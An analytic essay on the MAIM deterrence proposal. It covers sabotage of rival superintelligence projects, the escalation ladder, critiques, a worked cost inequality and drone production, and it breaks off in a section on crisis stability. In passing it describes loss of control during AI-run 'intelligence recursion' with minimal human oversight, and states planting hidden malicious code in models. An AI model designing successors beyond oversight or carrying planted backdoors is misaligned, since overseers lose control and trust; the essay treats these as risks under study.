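# Fielding AI-enabled weapons and drones while deterring rival superintelligence projects

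## The proposal to deter superintelligence projects and compete in weapons

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed deterrence regime in which states sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through artificial intelligence, so that the prospect of sabotage discourages such bids. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed it that March in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which also urged states to keep competing in AI-enabled weapons, including drones. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang at the time ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear first strike because the other could still destroy it in return.

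The paper entered an American debate that already treated AI as a race with China. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, trace this narrative into 2026, quoting President Trump, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They think such a race could end in a rival's victory, in war, or in humanity's loss of control over AI, and they add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Hendrycks and his co-authors also reject the Manhattan Project plan, mainly because they doubt that rivals would let it go ahead unopposed.

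### Terms

Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". A program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the idea as a system that exceeds human capabilities across all strategically important domains, which is probably closer to what would worry a defense ministry.

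Frontier models are the most capable general AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are frontier labs. A lab makes a model in a training run. For weeks or months, many thousands of specialized chips adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, until it performs well. The chips sit in a data center, a site that holds networked servers and their power supply and cooling. After the run, the weights are in effect a very large file that a thief could copy. The same site may then run copies of the finished model for ordinary customers, so a satellite photograph of a data center reveals little about what its chips are doing.

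A one-way attack drone is an uncrewed aircraft that flies into its target and explodes. CENTCOM's *U.S. Launches One-Way-Attack Drone Force in the Middle East* (2025), a press release from the American military command for that region, announced the first US squadron of these drones there. Its drone, LUCAS, has a long range, can operate autonomously, and can be launched by catapult, with rocket assistance, or from a vehicle. LUCAS is designed to be built in large numbers, and Schauer (2025), in *Low-cost combat attack system tested at U.S. Army Yuma Proving Ground*, compares the hopes for it to the Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American shipyards built by the thousand during the Second World War.

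### The deterrence argument

A rival that built a superintelligence and kept control of it would have, in effect, an unlimited staff of superhuman scientists and engineers. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the original paper, worry less about any particular weapon than about the rival developing and fielding one breakthrough after another faster than anyone could respond. The rival might even find a way around nuclear deterrence. Rendall and colleagues collect some of the ways analysts have imagined, such as locating an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or building an impenetrable missile defense. They also report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures would defeat these schemes even if a superintelligence devised them. The argument can still hold if Fearon is right, because a government that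 merely fears losing its nuclear deterrent has a motive to act. Promises of peaceful use would do little to ease that fear. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that such a promise from the United States would not reassure Russia.

If the rival loses control of its superintelligence, everyone is in danger, including the rival and its allies.

A careful superintelligence project is the most likely to give a rival sole control, and a careless one is the most likely to leave nobody in control. A state that fears both outcomes therefore has a reason to stop the project whatever it believes about the people running it, whereas a state that feared only one could relax if it thought that outcome unlikely. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an opinion piece that accompanied the paper's release, applies this reasoning to a Chinese lead. It argues that the United States would face an existential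 threat whether or not Beijing could control what it was building, and might rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centers. Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would have the same reason to threaten American ones.

Hendrycks and Khoja grant that the United States and China are probably only months apart, but they worry that an "intelligence recursion" could suddenly widen the gap. This is their term for AI research and development done without human researchers, unlike today's AI-assisted research. Each generation of AI would design the next at machine speed, and a lead of months could become one that no rival could close. They also expect control to be weakest during a recursion, because the systems would have broad license to design their successors with minimal human oversight. They therefore single out recursion as the activity that a threat of sabotage should deter.

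The argument also depends on sabotage being feasible, and the authors think it is easy. Frontier development requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware at sites too large and hot to hide easily underground. Hendrycks and colleagues argue in the original paper that if a state tried to bury its data centers anyway, construction would take several times as long and leave less money for chips. Rivals could also interfere with the construction or keep using hackers and insiders. Security at most labs is lax. The supply chain for the best chips is fragile, and Hendrycks and Khoja estimate that a powerful state could block it for months or years. A lab could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and effort away from staying ahead.

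MAIM is supposed to deter states because a project loses most of its appeal if a state expects rivals to disable it before completion. Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation is already forming and that states need only recognize it, without a treaty to get it started. Unlike MAD, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM threatens preemption. The rival acts when it sees an imminent danger, and the penalty is the loss of the project. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They also say that the threat works even if the victim never learns who carried out the sabotage. They want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can move to a deterrence regime that they can verify.

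The paper forecasts that states will threaten each other's projects whether or not anyone recommends it, and advises on how to make those threats less dangerous. In the appended questions and answers, the authors write that they are not advocating attacks. Critics such as Delaney dispute several parts of the forecast, including whether a state would see the danger in time and whether the threat would deter a determined rival.

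### The escalation ladder and its upkeep

An escalation ladder is an ordered list of increasingly severe hostile acts. Hendrycks and colleagues give an example for AI with five rungs:

1. Espionage. Intelligence agencies find out what a rival is building and how far along it is.
2. Covert sabotage. Insiders, some of them perhaps under blackmail, tamper with model weights, training data or chip factories, while hackers quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model disappoints. The precedent is Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges.
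3. Overt cyberattack. The attacker gives up on concealment and goes after the cooling systems of a data center or the power plants near it.
4. Kinetic attack, that is, an attack by physical force, such as a missile or an explosive drone. The authors expect that some leaders may contemplate this but think it is probably unnecessary.
5. Broader hostilities. The state threatens things that have nothing to do with AI, or climbs the escalation ladders that already exist between the two countries.

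The proposal uses the term "maiming attack" for any attack on a rival's AI project, from corrupting a data set to a missile strike. It advises states to rely mostly on software and to expand their arsenal of cyberattacks so that they seldom have to consider missiles. A training run that fails because of sabotage can appear to have failed by bad luck, since the results of training are hard to predict even without interference.

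In Hendrycks and Khoja's account, a state uses the lower rungs of the escalation ladder to show rising discomfort and a readiness to go further, which gives the other side a chance to stop. Sabotage that the victim mistakes for a software bug helps the attacker avoid a diplomatic quarrel, but it doesn't convey that warning.

To maintain the regime, states should also tell each other their escalation ladders in advance, much as nuclear rivals mapped the steps toward a launch, so that the target of a cyberattack on a data center does not mistake it for the start of a general war. For the same reason, Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep advanced chips from rogue regimes and extremists, who may not respond to threats as a cautious government would.

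The proposal would also put large data centers in remote places, as nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that a strike on one would not kill a city's population and drag both countries into a wider war.

Hendrycks and Khoja also advise states not to harden AI development against sabotage in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar restraint in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited their missile defenses. A side that could withstand retaliation would have less reason to fear starting a war. Likewise, rivals cannot deter an AI project that they cannot attack, and if they see a state building such defenses, they may decide to strike before it finishes.

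The remaining measure is transparency. A state can use the threat of maiming to demand inspections of a rival's data centers. Both sides could benefit, since without inspections a nervous government might attack a site that only runs public chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish destabilizing projects from acceptable uses, and to leave everyday AI services alone. One method they suggest is to have an AI examine the code and commands on site and report only whether the operator is keeping to the declared limits, which would protect commercial and military secrets. Hendrycks and Khoja also propose checking where chips are located. They call work on such methods promising but concede that it is at an early stage.

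### What the paper recommends for military strength

The strategy combines deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation would keep dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into the models. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* says a state can limit the threats through deterrence and nonproliferation while still using AI to add to its national strength.

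Section 6.1, on military strength, opens the chapter on competitiveness. In it, Hendrycks and colleagues describe adopting AI-enabled weapons as increasingly essential. They pay particular attention to drones, which have become central to modern warfare. A military that buys drones or their parts from a potential enemy can lose its supply just when it needs replacements, so they recommend securing the supply chain. The TIME piece recommends the same for military technology generally. It also calls American reliance on Taiwan for AI chips "a glaring vulnerability" and recommends more chip design and manufacturing in the United States.

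Section 6.1 also covers command and control, the arrangements through which commanders learn what is happening and give orders. The authors want militaries to use AI in these systems because it can speed up battlefield decisions, but to introduce it carefully and keep human judgment over what the systems do. Requiring a person's approval is not enough, because an operator who has seconds to respond and approves one machine recommendation after another has formal authority but very little actual control.

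Rendall and colleagues give further reasons for care, which extend to nuclear weapons. They fear that a race would push states to automate warfare and shorten the time for decisions in a crisis, until some government hands part of a launch decision to a machine. They cite the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system as a precedent. Several nuclear states have given assurances against this, but a weaker state that is losing ground might still find automation attractive. They also point out that adversaries can manipulate frontier AI systems, and that officials who forget such limits may rely too heavily on a machine's judgment in a crisis. These arguments support the human control that section 6.1 recommends. They also weigh against haste, and it is hard to see how a military that adopts AI to decide faster than its enemy can avoid it.

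Section 6.1 also lists cyber offense, alongside command and control, as a field where militaries should integrate AI with care. The deterrence chapter presents it as the preferred means of sabotaging a rival's project. For this one capability, the two policies support each other, because a state that builds AI hackers for war is also building tools to enforce MAIM.

In other respects, it is less clear that the two policies fit together. The proposal forbids bids for superintelligence and permits AI-enabled weapons, although Hendrycks and Khoja count "next-generation drones" among the superweapons that a superintelligence might produce. Deterrence also requires a state to accept things that armed forces normally resist. It must let rivals learn what its largest data centers are doing and leave those sites open to attack, even if its own weapons and command systems depend on the models inside.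 This leaves open whether a state can arm itself with AI quickly while both enforcing the deterrence regime and submitting to it.

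## When a state would sabotage a rival's AI project

A government can announce both policies without contradicting itself. In practice they are compatible only if arming with AI leaves the threat of sabotage about as effective, and about as safe to make, as it would otherwise have been. Four conditions would have to hold:

1. Rivals can tell weapons programs from bids for superintelligence.
2. Weapons do not weaken the threat of sabotage.
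3. Weapons do not make sabotage likelier to start a war.
4. Weapons programs do not turn into the forbidden project.

The following sections test these conditions. The conditions would matter little if the threat of sabotage were empty, because weapons cannot undermine a deterrent that never worked. Several analysts think the threat is close to empty.

### The argument in three premises

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the deterrence argument into three premises. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States leads and China is the potential saboteur, though he thinks Russia might have more reason to attack because it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

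1. China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Either the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power.
2. If China expects this, it will attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months.
3. If China does so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

He gives the premises probabilities of roughly 70%, 60% and 60%, each assuming the earlier ones hold, which multiply to about 25%. The figures are one analyst's judgment, but they show how an argument can be probably wrong even when each step is probably right.

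### Whether China would fear for its survival

The main reason to doubt that China would expect disempowerment is its nuclear arsenal. James Fearon argues in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that countermeasures would defeat any attempt to neutralize such an arsenal. A disarming first strike would have to work the first time, without a realistic test, against a defender who can use decoys, randomize, cut systems off from outside networks or find other ways to deliver warheads. Even a state with an enormous lead in conventional arms could not safely invade a rival that kept some of its nuclear weapons.

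In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American policy research organization, doubts that there will be a decisive moment. He expects superintelligence to arrive through a long series of small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, and thinks many of the gains will take years to become usable goods or weapons. He adds that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

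Both arguments are about what superintelligence could do, but the premise is about what Beijing will believe. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller, also of RAND, points out that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, develop a framework of the variables that shape this risk. In *Import AI 430* (2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reduces the question to whether people believe in powerful AI. He warns that advisers who explain to officials how much AI could change the world may also give them a reason for war. This is especially awkward for supporters of MAIM, because their regime needs alarmed rivals. Delaney lists making China more concerned about a race to superintelligence among the policies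 that someone who wanted the regime might pursue.

Hendrycks and Khoja don't think officials need much persuading, because spying on a rival's technology and preparing to disrupt it is routine work for intelligence agencies and cyber commands. They also assume that Chinese analysts are as alert as American ones. In response to the view that AI progress will be gradual, they raise the possibility of an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research. The disagreement depends largely on how sharply automated research would accelerate, and neither side can show that in advance.

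### Whether the threat is credible

Mueller, Mazarr and their RAND colleague Iskander Rehman criticized the comparison with nuclear deterrence in a commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. As Mazarr later summarized their argument, neither country can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, intelligence about the other side's progress would seldom be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and no obvious threshold marks when to start one. The three expected each side to watch the other with near paranoia, in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that MAIM gets the logic of the Cold War backwards because it requires both sides to be ready to strike first, whereas peace then depended on neither side being able to gain by doing so.

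In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney attribute the success of nuclear deterrence to seven features: an unmistakable trigger, visible warning, a known attacker, forces that survive a first strike, retaliation that almost certainly succeeds, weapons that stay under their owner's control, and a shared understanding of all this. For AI, they judge the trigger, the warning, the known attacker and the shared understanding to be missing, and the other three features to be uncertain.

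Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard for a threat of preemption. Their reply removes the requirements for surviving forces and a known attacker, which matter only for retaliation. A state that means to disable a project must still recognize when to act and have an attack that works.

On the trigger, they answer that deterrence can work even when the threshold is quite vague. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. Wildeford and Delaney use similar evidence for the opposite purpose, as a reason for China to hesitate before sabotaging an American AI project. They cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which said that the United States might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and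 Delaney's argument seems stronger. If a vague nuclear threat has helped protect the American power grid, it could also protect American data centers, including one that hosts a superintelligence project.

Norms also weigh against sabotage, since most governments now regard training a model as ordinary business and a missile strike on a data center as an outrage. The RAND commentary called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defense. They expect norms to follow strategic interests, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also think critics often blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack early even without a written doctrine. A country with a weak AI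 program, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

Barnett and Scher (2025) give a more sympathetic analysis in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI development. They call the situation "Threat of Sabotage" and regard it as a possible default. They say its stability depends mainly on whether states can see enough of each other's projects, and can sabotage them, within the "breakout time", the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level.

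For sabotage to remain possible, security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough to let rival governments in. Each act of sabotage would also teach the victim how to prevent the next one, so states might run out of workable methods. Barnett and Scher suggest that states could lengthen breakout times by dismantling data centers and chip plants, much as naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922. A military that had built AI into its weapons and command systems would be reluctant to scrap the computers those systems run on.

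### Whether the target would stop

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against a checklist drawn from the study of deterrence, and finds it weakest on red lines and on what sabotage can achieve. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to a saved copy if someone corrupts the run. Stuxnet, the usual precedent, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI computing is spread over different hardware and several operators, so somebody could cut the power before malicious code reached most of it. *Refining MAIM* also describes tabletop exercises its author watched, in which teams playing the United States and China sabotaged each other, but both usually carried on more slowly. The author concedes that this evidence is thin, but it matches the technical argument.

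MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial, which persuades a rival that its project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which persuades it that the deterrer will hurt it in other ways enough to outweigh the benefits of success. Maiming attacks are a form of denial, but if they only delay the project, a government that believes its survival is at stake may accept the delay. The deterrer would then have to threaten things unrelated to AI, which is far more likely to end in war.

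The RAND commentary also objected that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or suffers sabotage, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat is useful even against a rival that continues. The rival would have to divert money from research to protection, and might choose safer methods than recursion if it knew that recursion drew the most severe attacks. If it hardened its sites and refused all inspection, other states would at least know what kind of rival they faced. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any government would race at all costs if it foresaw such a response. Still, this is a more modest case for deterrence than the original proposal made, in which no power dares to attempt a monopoly.

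Washington might yield for political reasons. Delaney supposes that American voters care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and that China would probably accept limits on its own program in return. An attack on American projects would be more likely to provoke escalation if China were racing ahead itself. But hawks might treat any settlement as surrender, and China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing. Delaney also describes how China could sabotage an American model without destroying anything. It might plant hidden malicious code in the model, or merely announce that it had, and the United States could then no longer trust the model for sensitive work. A military that relied on AI would have the most to lose from such an announcement.

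Some of the critics would stop relying on AI projects being vulnerable to sabotage. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to preempt each other's AI progress, while each disperses, conceals and hardens its AI infrastructure so that an attack would gain little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI industry, along with new ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. Resilience is the easier policy to combine with weapons programs, because armed forces already want their computers to survive an attack, but it is a danger to MAIM. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which defends deterrence, warns that if frontier projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

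### A worked example

A simple inequality shows how these disputes combine in a single decision, and what changes when the site in question also serves a military. It is an illustration in invented units, and only the comparisons between cases mean anything. A state sabotages a site if

s·q·L + M > C + (1 − q)·W

where

- q is the chance, as the attacker sees it, that the site hosts a bid for superintelligence;
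- s is the chance that the attack succeeds;
- L is the loss the attacker averts by stopping a real bid;
- M is the ordinary military gain from the strike, whatever the site hosts;
- C is the cost of retaliation;
- W is the cost of hitting the wrong target.

The left side is the expected benefit and the right side the expected cost. Solving for q gives the degree of suspicion at which an attack becomes worthwhile:

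q > (C + W − M) / (s·L + W)

All three cases use L = 100, s = 0.5 and W = 20. For a purely commercial data center in peacetime, C is 10 and M is 0, so the threshold is 30/70, or about 0.43. The other two cases change only C, the cost of retaliation, and M, the military gain.

| Site and circumstances | C | M | Attack if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial site, peacetime | 10 | 0 | 0.43 |
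| Site that also serves the military, peacetime | 30 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Site that also serves the military, war already under way | 2 | 10 | 0.17 |

When an armed force uses an AI site, a rival has more reason to avoid attacking it in peacetime but more reason to attack it during a war. In peacetime, an attack on computers that an armed force depends on can look like the start of a general war, and the victim is likely to respond accordingly. Delaney writes that an attack on AI infrastructure may seem more escalatory than the attacker intended, because the infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power. Once the two countries are at war, one more strike adds little to the retaliation the attacker can expect, and it also weakens the forces the attacker is fighting.

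The few real cases fit the wartime half of this result. Barnett and Scher observe that even the historical examples of sabotage come mostly from wartime, and Delaney thinks that attacks on AI infrastructure on American soil would seem less outlandish if fighting had already begun over Taiwan. Iran was at war with the United States when it attacked Amazon's data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). U.S. forces were processing targeting data on Amazon's infrastructure in the region, according to CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*.

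The peacetime and wartime results are both bad for deterrence. Suppose a rival puts the chance of a superintelligence bid at 0.6. In peacetime it would sabotage a commercial site but leave alone one that also served the military. This gives a government that wants to protect a forbidden project a reason to run some military services in the same building. In wartime the rival would attack the shared site even if it put the chance at only 0.2. A country that had given up superintelligence, and had gone a long way toward proving it, would be no safer for it. If M rose above 22 in the wartime case, the threshold would fall below zero, and the rival would attack even if it were certain that the site hosted no bid. Such a strike may well set back a superintelligence project, but the threat of it doesn't deter one, because abandoning the project wouldn't prevent the strike.

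The published objections are mostly claims about the size of these quantities. If Fearon is right, L is smaller. L is also smaller if MIRI is right, because an attack that only delays a project averts less of the loss. If Wildeford and Delaney are right about nuclear retaliation, C is larger, and once C reaches 50 in the peacetime cases, an attack is not worthwhile at any level of suspicion. Hardening lowers s. If s drops from 0.5 to 0.25, the threshold for the commercial site rises from 0.43 to 0.67, and attacking the peacetime site that serves the military is no longer worthwhile even for a rival that is certain of its suspicions. Hardening and military use together can therefore prevent an attack that neither would prevent alone.

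Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues sorts the ways to avert an attack on AI development into protection, threats of retaliation, and reassurance. In the inequality, protection lowers s, threats of retaliation raise C, and reassurance can lower q, for example when inspectors confirm what a site is doing. MAIM relies on reassurance and calls for states to limit protection, but a military that stores its own systems in a data center will want all three.

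### What the inequality leaves out

The quantities are not independent. W probably falls in wartime, because a state has reason to hit an enemy's military computers even if they turn out to host no superintelligence project. With W at 5 instead of 20, the attacker in the wartime case would strike regardless of what it believed about superintelligence. The example also treats sabotage as a single act, although a state can choose between methods. A cyberattack might be less likely than a missile to provoke retaliation but also less likely to succeed, so each method has its own threshold.

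The comparison in the table ignores that military use might also change q. Secrecy around a defense contract could make a harmless site look suspicious. If that raised a rival's estimate from 0.5 to 0.75, the site would lose its peacetime protection. The contract could equally provide an innocent explanation for the guards and secrecy that a superintelligence project would need anyway. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection by Kreps and colleagues, want a cartel of leading states and companies to make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for instance through distinct hardware or watermarks. This would only partly help MAIM, since a rival would still have to distinguish military AI from a bid for superintelligence.

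The inequality covers one decision-maker at one moment. Its largest omissions are time and the other side's choices, so it leaves out the pressure that two frightened governments can put on each other. A government that doubts its information can wait for better information, but it risks waiting too long. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, describes how such decisions could go wrong. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a surge toward superintelligence, and begin sabotage without good reason. Or they might miss a real breakthrough and lose everything. China would know that Washington was weighing these errors, and it might attack first if it expected to be attacked on mere suspicion.

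## Mass-produced AI drones and crisis stability

Governments suspected each other of planning to strike long before AI, and the weapons they field can ease that suspicion or make it worse. If large drone forces make crises more volatile, a maiming attack on a rival's AI project is more likely to start a war, and the weapons that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend would undermine the deterrence they propose.

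### What AI does in a drone

The term "AI-enabled" covers machines with very different abilities. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that people still steer most of the drones in Ukraine by remote control. In the commonest small type, the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a pilot watches the picture from the drone's camera and flies it into the target. Software can take over parts of that job:

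1. Navigation without GPS. An enemy can jam satellite signals, so the drone works out its position by comparing what its camera sees with a stored map, or by tracking how the ground moves beneath it.
2. Terminal guidance. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and the drone follows it for the last stretch even if jamming cuts the radio link.
3. Target recognition. The software marks what looks like a tank or a radar, and a person decides whether to attack it.
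4. Coordination in a swarm. The drones divide up the work among themselves and adjust as some of them are lost.
5. Selection of targets without a human. The drone searches an area and attacks whatever matches its instructions.

The later abilities on this list don't always need better AI than the earlier ones. Israel's Harpy, a 1990s design, can find and attack radars by itself because it homes in on their signals, which takes far less computing than telling a tank from a tractor. Swarming is probably the hardest of the five. Scharre points out that 10,000 drones hunting separately are very different from 10,000 working together, which could attack from many directions at once and repair their own communications network. He expects the shift to swarm warfare to take decades.

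The American government says it is buying "artificial intelligence-enabled" drones but does not specify which of these abilities they must have. The less advanced abilities are reassuring for the deterrence regime. Terminal guidance software runs on a small chip inside the drone, and training it takes a tiny fraction of the computing that a frontier model needs. Drone factories are full of motors and batteries, so a foreign intelligence agency would not mistake one for a superintelligence project.

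### What states have built

In August 2023, the Pentagon announced Replicator, its first attempt to buy drones in bulk, and promised thousands of uncrewed systems within two years. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025) explains that combat power spread over many cheap machines is harder to destroy than the same power in a few expensive ones, and that an enemy may have to use an interceptor missile that costs far more than the drone it brings down. By the summer of 2025, the military had fielded only hundreds, according to a former defense official. The Pentagon later told The Washington Times (2025) that it had moved the whole portfolio to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group within Special Operations Command.

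In the Department of Defense memo *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (July 2025), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the services to treat small drones as consumable goods, more like munitions than aircraft. Colonels and naval captains could now buy and test them on their own authority. Hegseth wanted every squad to have expendable drones by the end of 2026, with units in the Indo-Pacific first in line, and American dominance in small drones by the end of 2027. He wrote that "our major risk is risk-avoidance" and wanted commanders to worry less about safety reviews and paperwork.

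The Department of War (the Defense Department's secondary name since September 2025) makes these purchases through its Drone Dominance Program. The program consists of four contests, called Gauntlets, held about six months apart. Military operators fly the entries through mission scenarios, and the best vendors get orders. The department's *As Promised, War Department Moving Out Fast on Drone Dominance*, from February 2026, describes a plan to buy 30,000 drones from twelve vendors in the first phase, at an average of $5,000 each, and 150,000 from five vendors in the last, at $2,300 each. Altogether the program would buy some 340,000 drones over two years. In June the goals were more modest. The department's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* puts the budget at $1.1 billion, the total at more than 200,000 drones by 2027, and the eventual price at about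 $3,000 each.

Deliveries have lagged behind orders. Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, counted 13,440 of 22,320 drones delivered by late August on the program's public tracker, although the whole batch was due within four and a half months of the March contest. Only three of eleven companies had finished. Roblin blames a shortage of parts. American law bars the military from using cheap Chinese motors, batteries and flight electronics, and Western factories don't yet make enough of their own. Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated this difficulty in a table of AI problems, which classes designing military drones as a "tame" technical task and securing the supply chain as "wicked", meaning open-ended and resistant to a purely technical fix.

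The drones are improving quickly. In the first Gauntlet, only 24% flew 10 kilometers. In the second, held at Fort Carson in Colorado, all eleven models in the long-distance test flew 15 kilometers, and the Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). Perennial Autonomy, which Roblin describes as associated with Eric Schmidt, led the long-distance category. It also holds a $500 million Pentagon contract for attack and interceptor drones. Schmidt, who recommended AI-enabled weapons with two co-authors in *Superintelligence Strategy*, therefore has ties to a company that sells them.

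In July, President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine was producing 10 million drones a year and aiming for 20 million, as reported by Struck-Feshchenko (2026) in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*. At that rate, Ukraine makes as many drones in half a day as the first American phase had delivered in over five months. Most are small FPV drones, and RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* puts their output for 2026 at 8 to 9 million. By October, the defense ministry had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and had contracted for 5.5 times as many, according to Powers (2026) in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*.

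Long-range drones are much scarcer, and the two sides look roughly level. Ukraine makes about 300 a day and plans for 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). Ukrainian military intelligence credits Russia with 10,000 drones a month, or a little over 300 a day, in NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes*. That figure must leave out FPV drones, which Roblin says both countries build by the million. Russia's order for 2026 exceeds 100,000, and Katola (2026), in *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them*, reports the Ukrainian view that the aim is to exhaust air defenses. In *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*, Fratsyvir (2026) reports Zelensky's statement that captured Russian documents allot $12 billion for 2027 to jet-powered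 drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. All these Russian numbers come from Ukraine, which has reasons to stress the threat.

China publishes no comparable count of its military drones, but its industrial strength is clear enough, since Ukraine and Russia both reached their output by assembling mass-produced Chinese parts. In a long war, China could probably build far more small drones than the United States, whichever country had the better AI.

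Much of what the Pentagon has sent to troops is for defense. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) reports that one Pentagon office delivered more than 25,000 systems in 2026 to Central Command, the military's headquarters for the Middle East. Over 24,000 of them were counter-drone systems, and only about 1,300 were one-way attack drones. The office had existed only since June, when Hegseth put most uncrewed systems, the defenses against them and the software for swarming under a single manager. The manager's powers, which Hegseth set out in the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), include halting the fielding of any system.

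Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, and an internal memo of November 30 scheduled it to begin operating on October 1, 2027. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon plans to name its choice of commander by January 7. A new command of this kind needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

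### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first in a confrontation. Arms-race stability means that neither side has a strong reason to build up quickly for fear of falling behind. Two states can have one without the other. Two navies might compete for decades to build missile submarines and still be fairly safe in a crisis, because neither could sink the other's fleet in one blow. Two states that each keep a handful of missiles on open launch pads might not be racing at all, but whichever fired first could disarm the other.

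A little arithmetic shows what drives crisis stability. Suppose a government believes there is a probability p that its rival is about to attack. A war that the government starts itself would cost it F. A war that begins with the rival's surprise attack would cost F + D, where D is the extra damage from being hit first. If the government waits and no attack comes, it pays nothing. Striking first is then the cheaper gamble when

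p > F / (F + D)

If F is 90 and D is 10, in invented units, the government must be 90% sure that an attack is coming before it gains anything by striking. If D rises to 60, the threshold falls to 60%. If D is zero, the government never gains by striking. The economist Thomas Schelling described in 1960 how this fear of attack can reinforce itself. Each side knows that the other is making the same calculation, so anything that makes one side more willing to strike also raises the other side's estimate of p.

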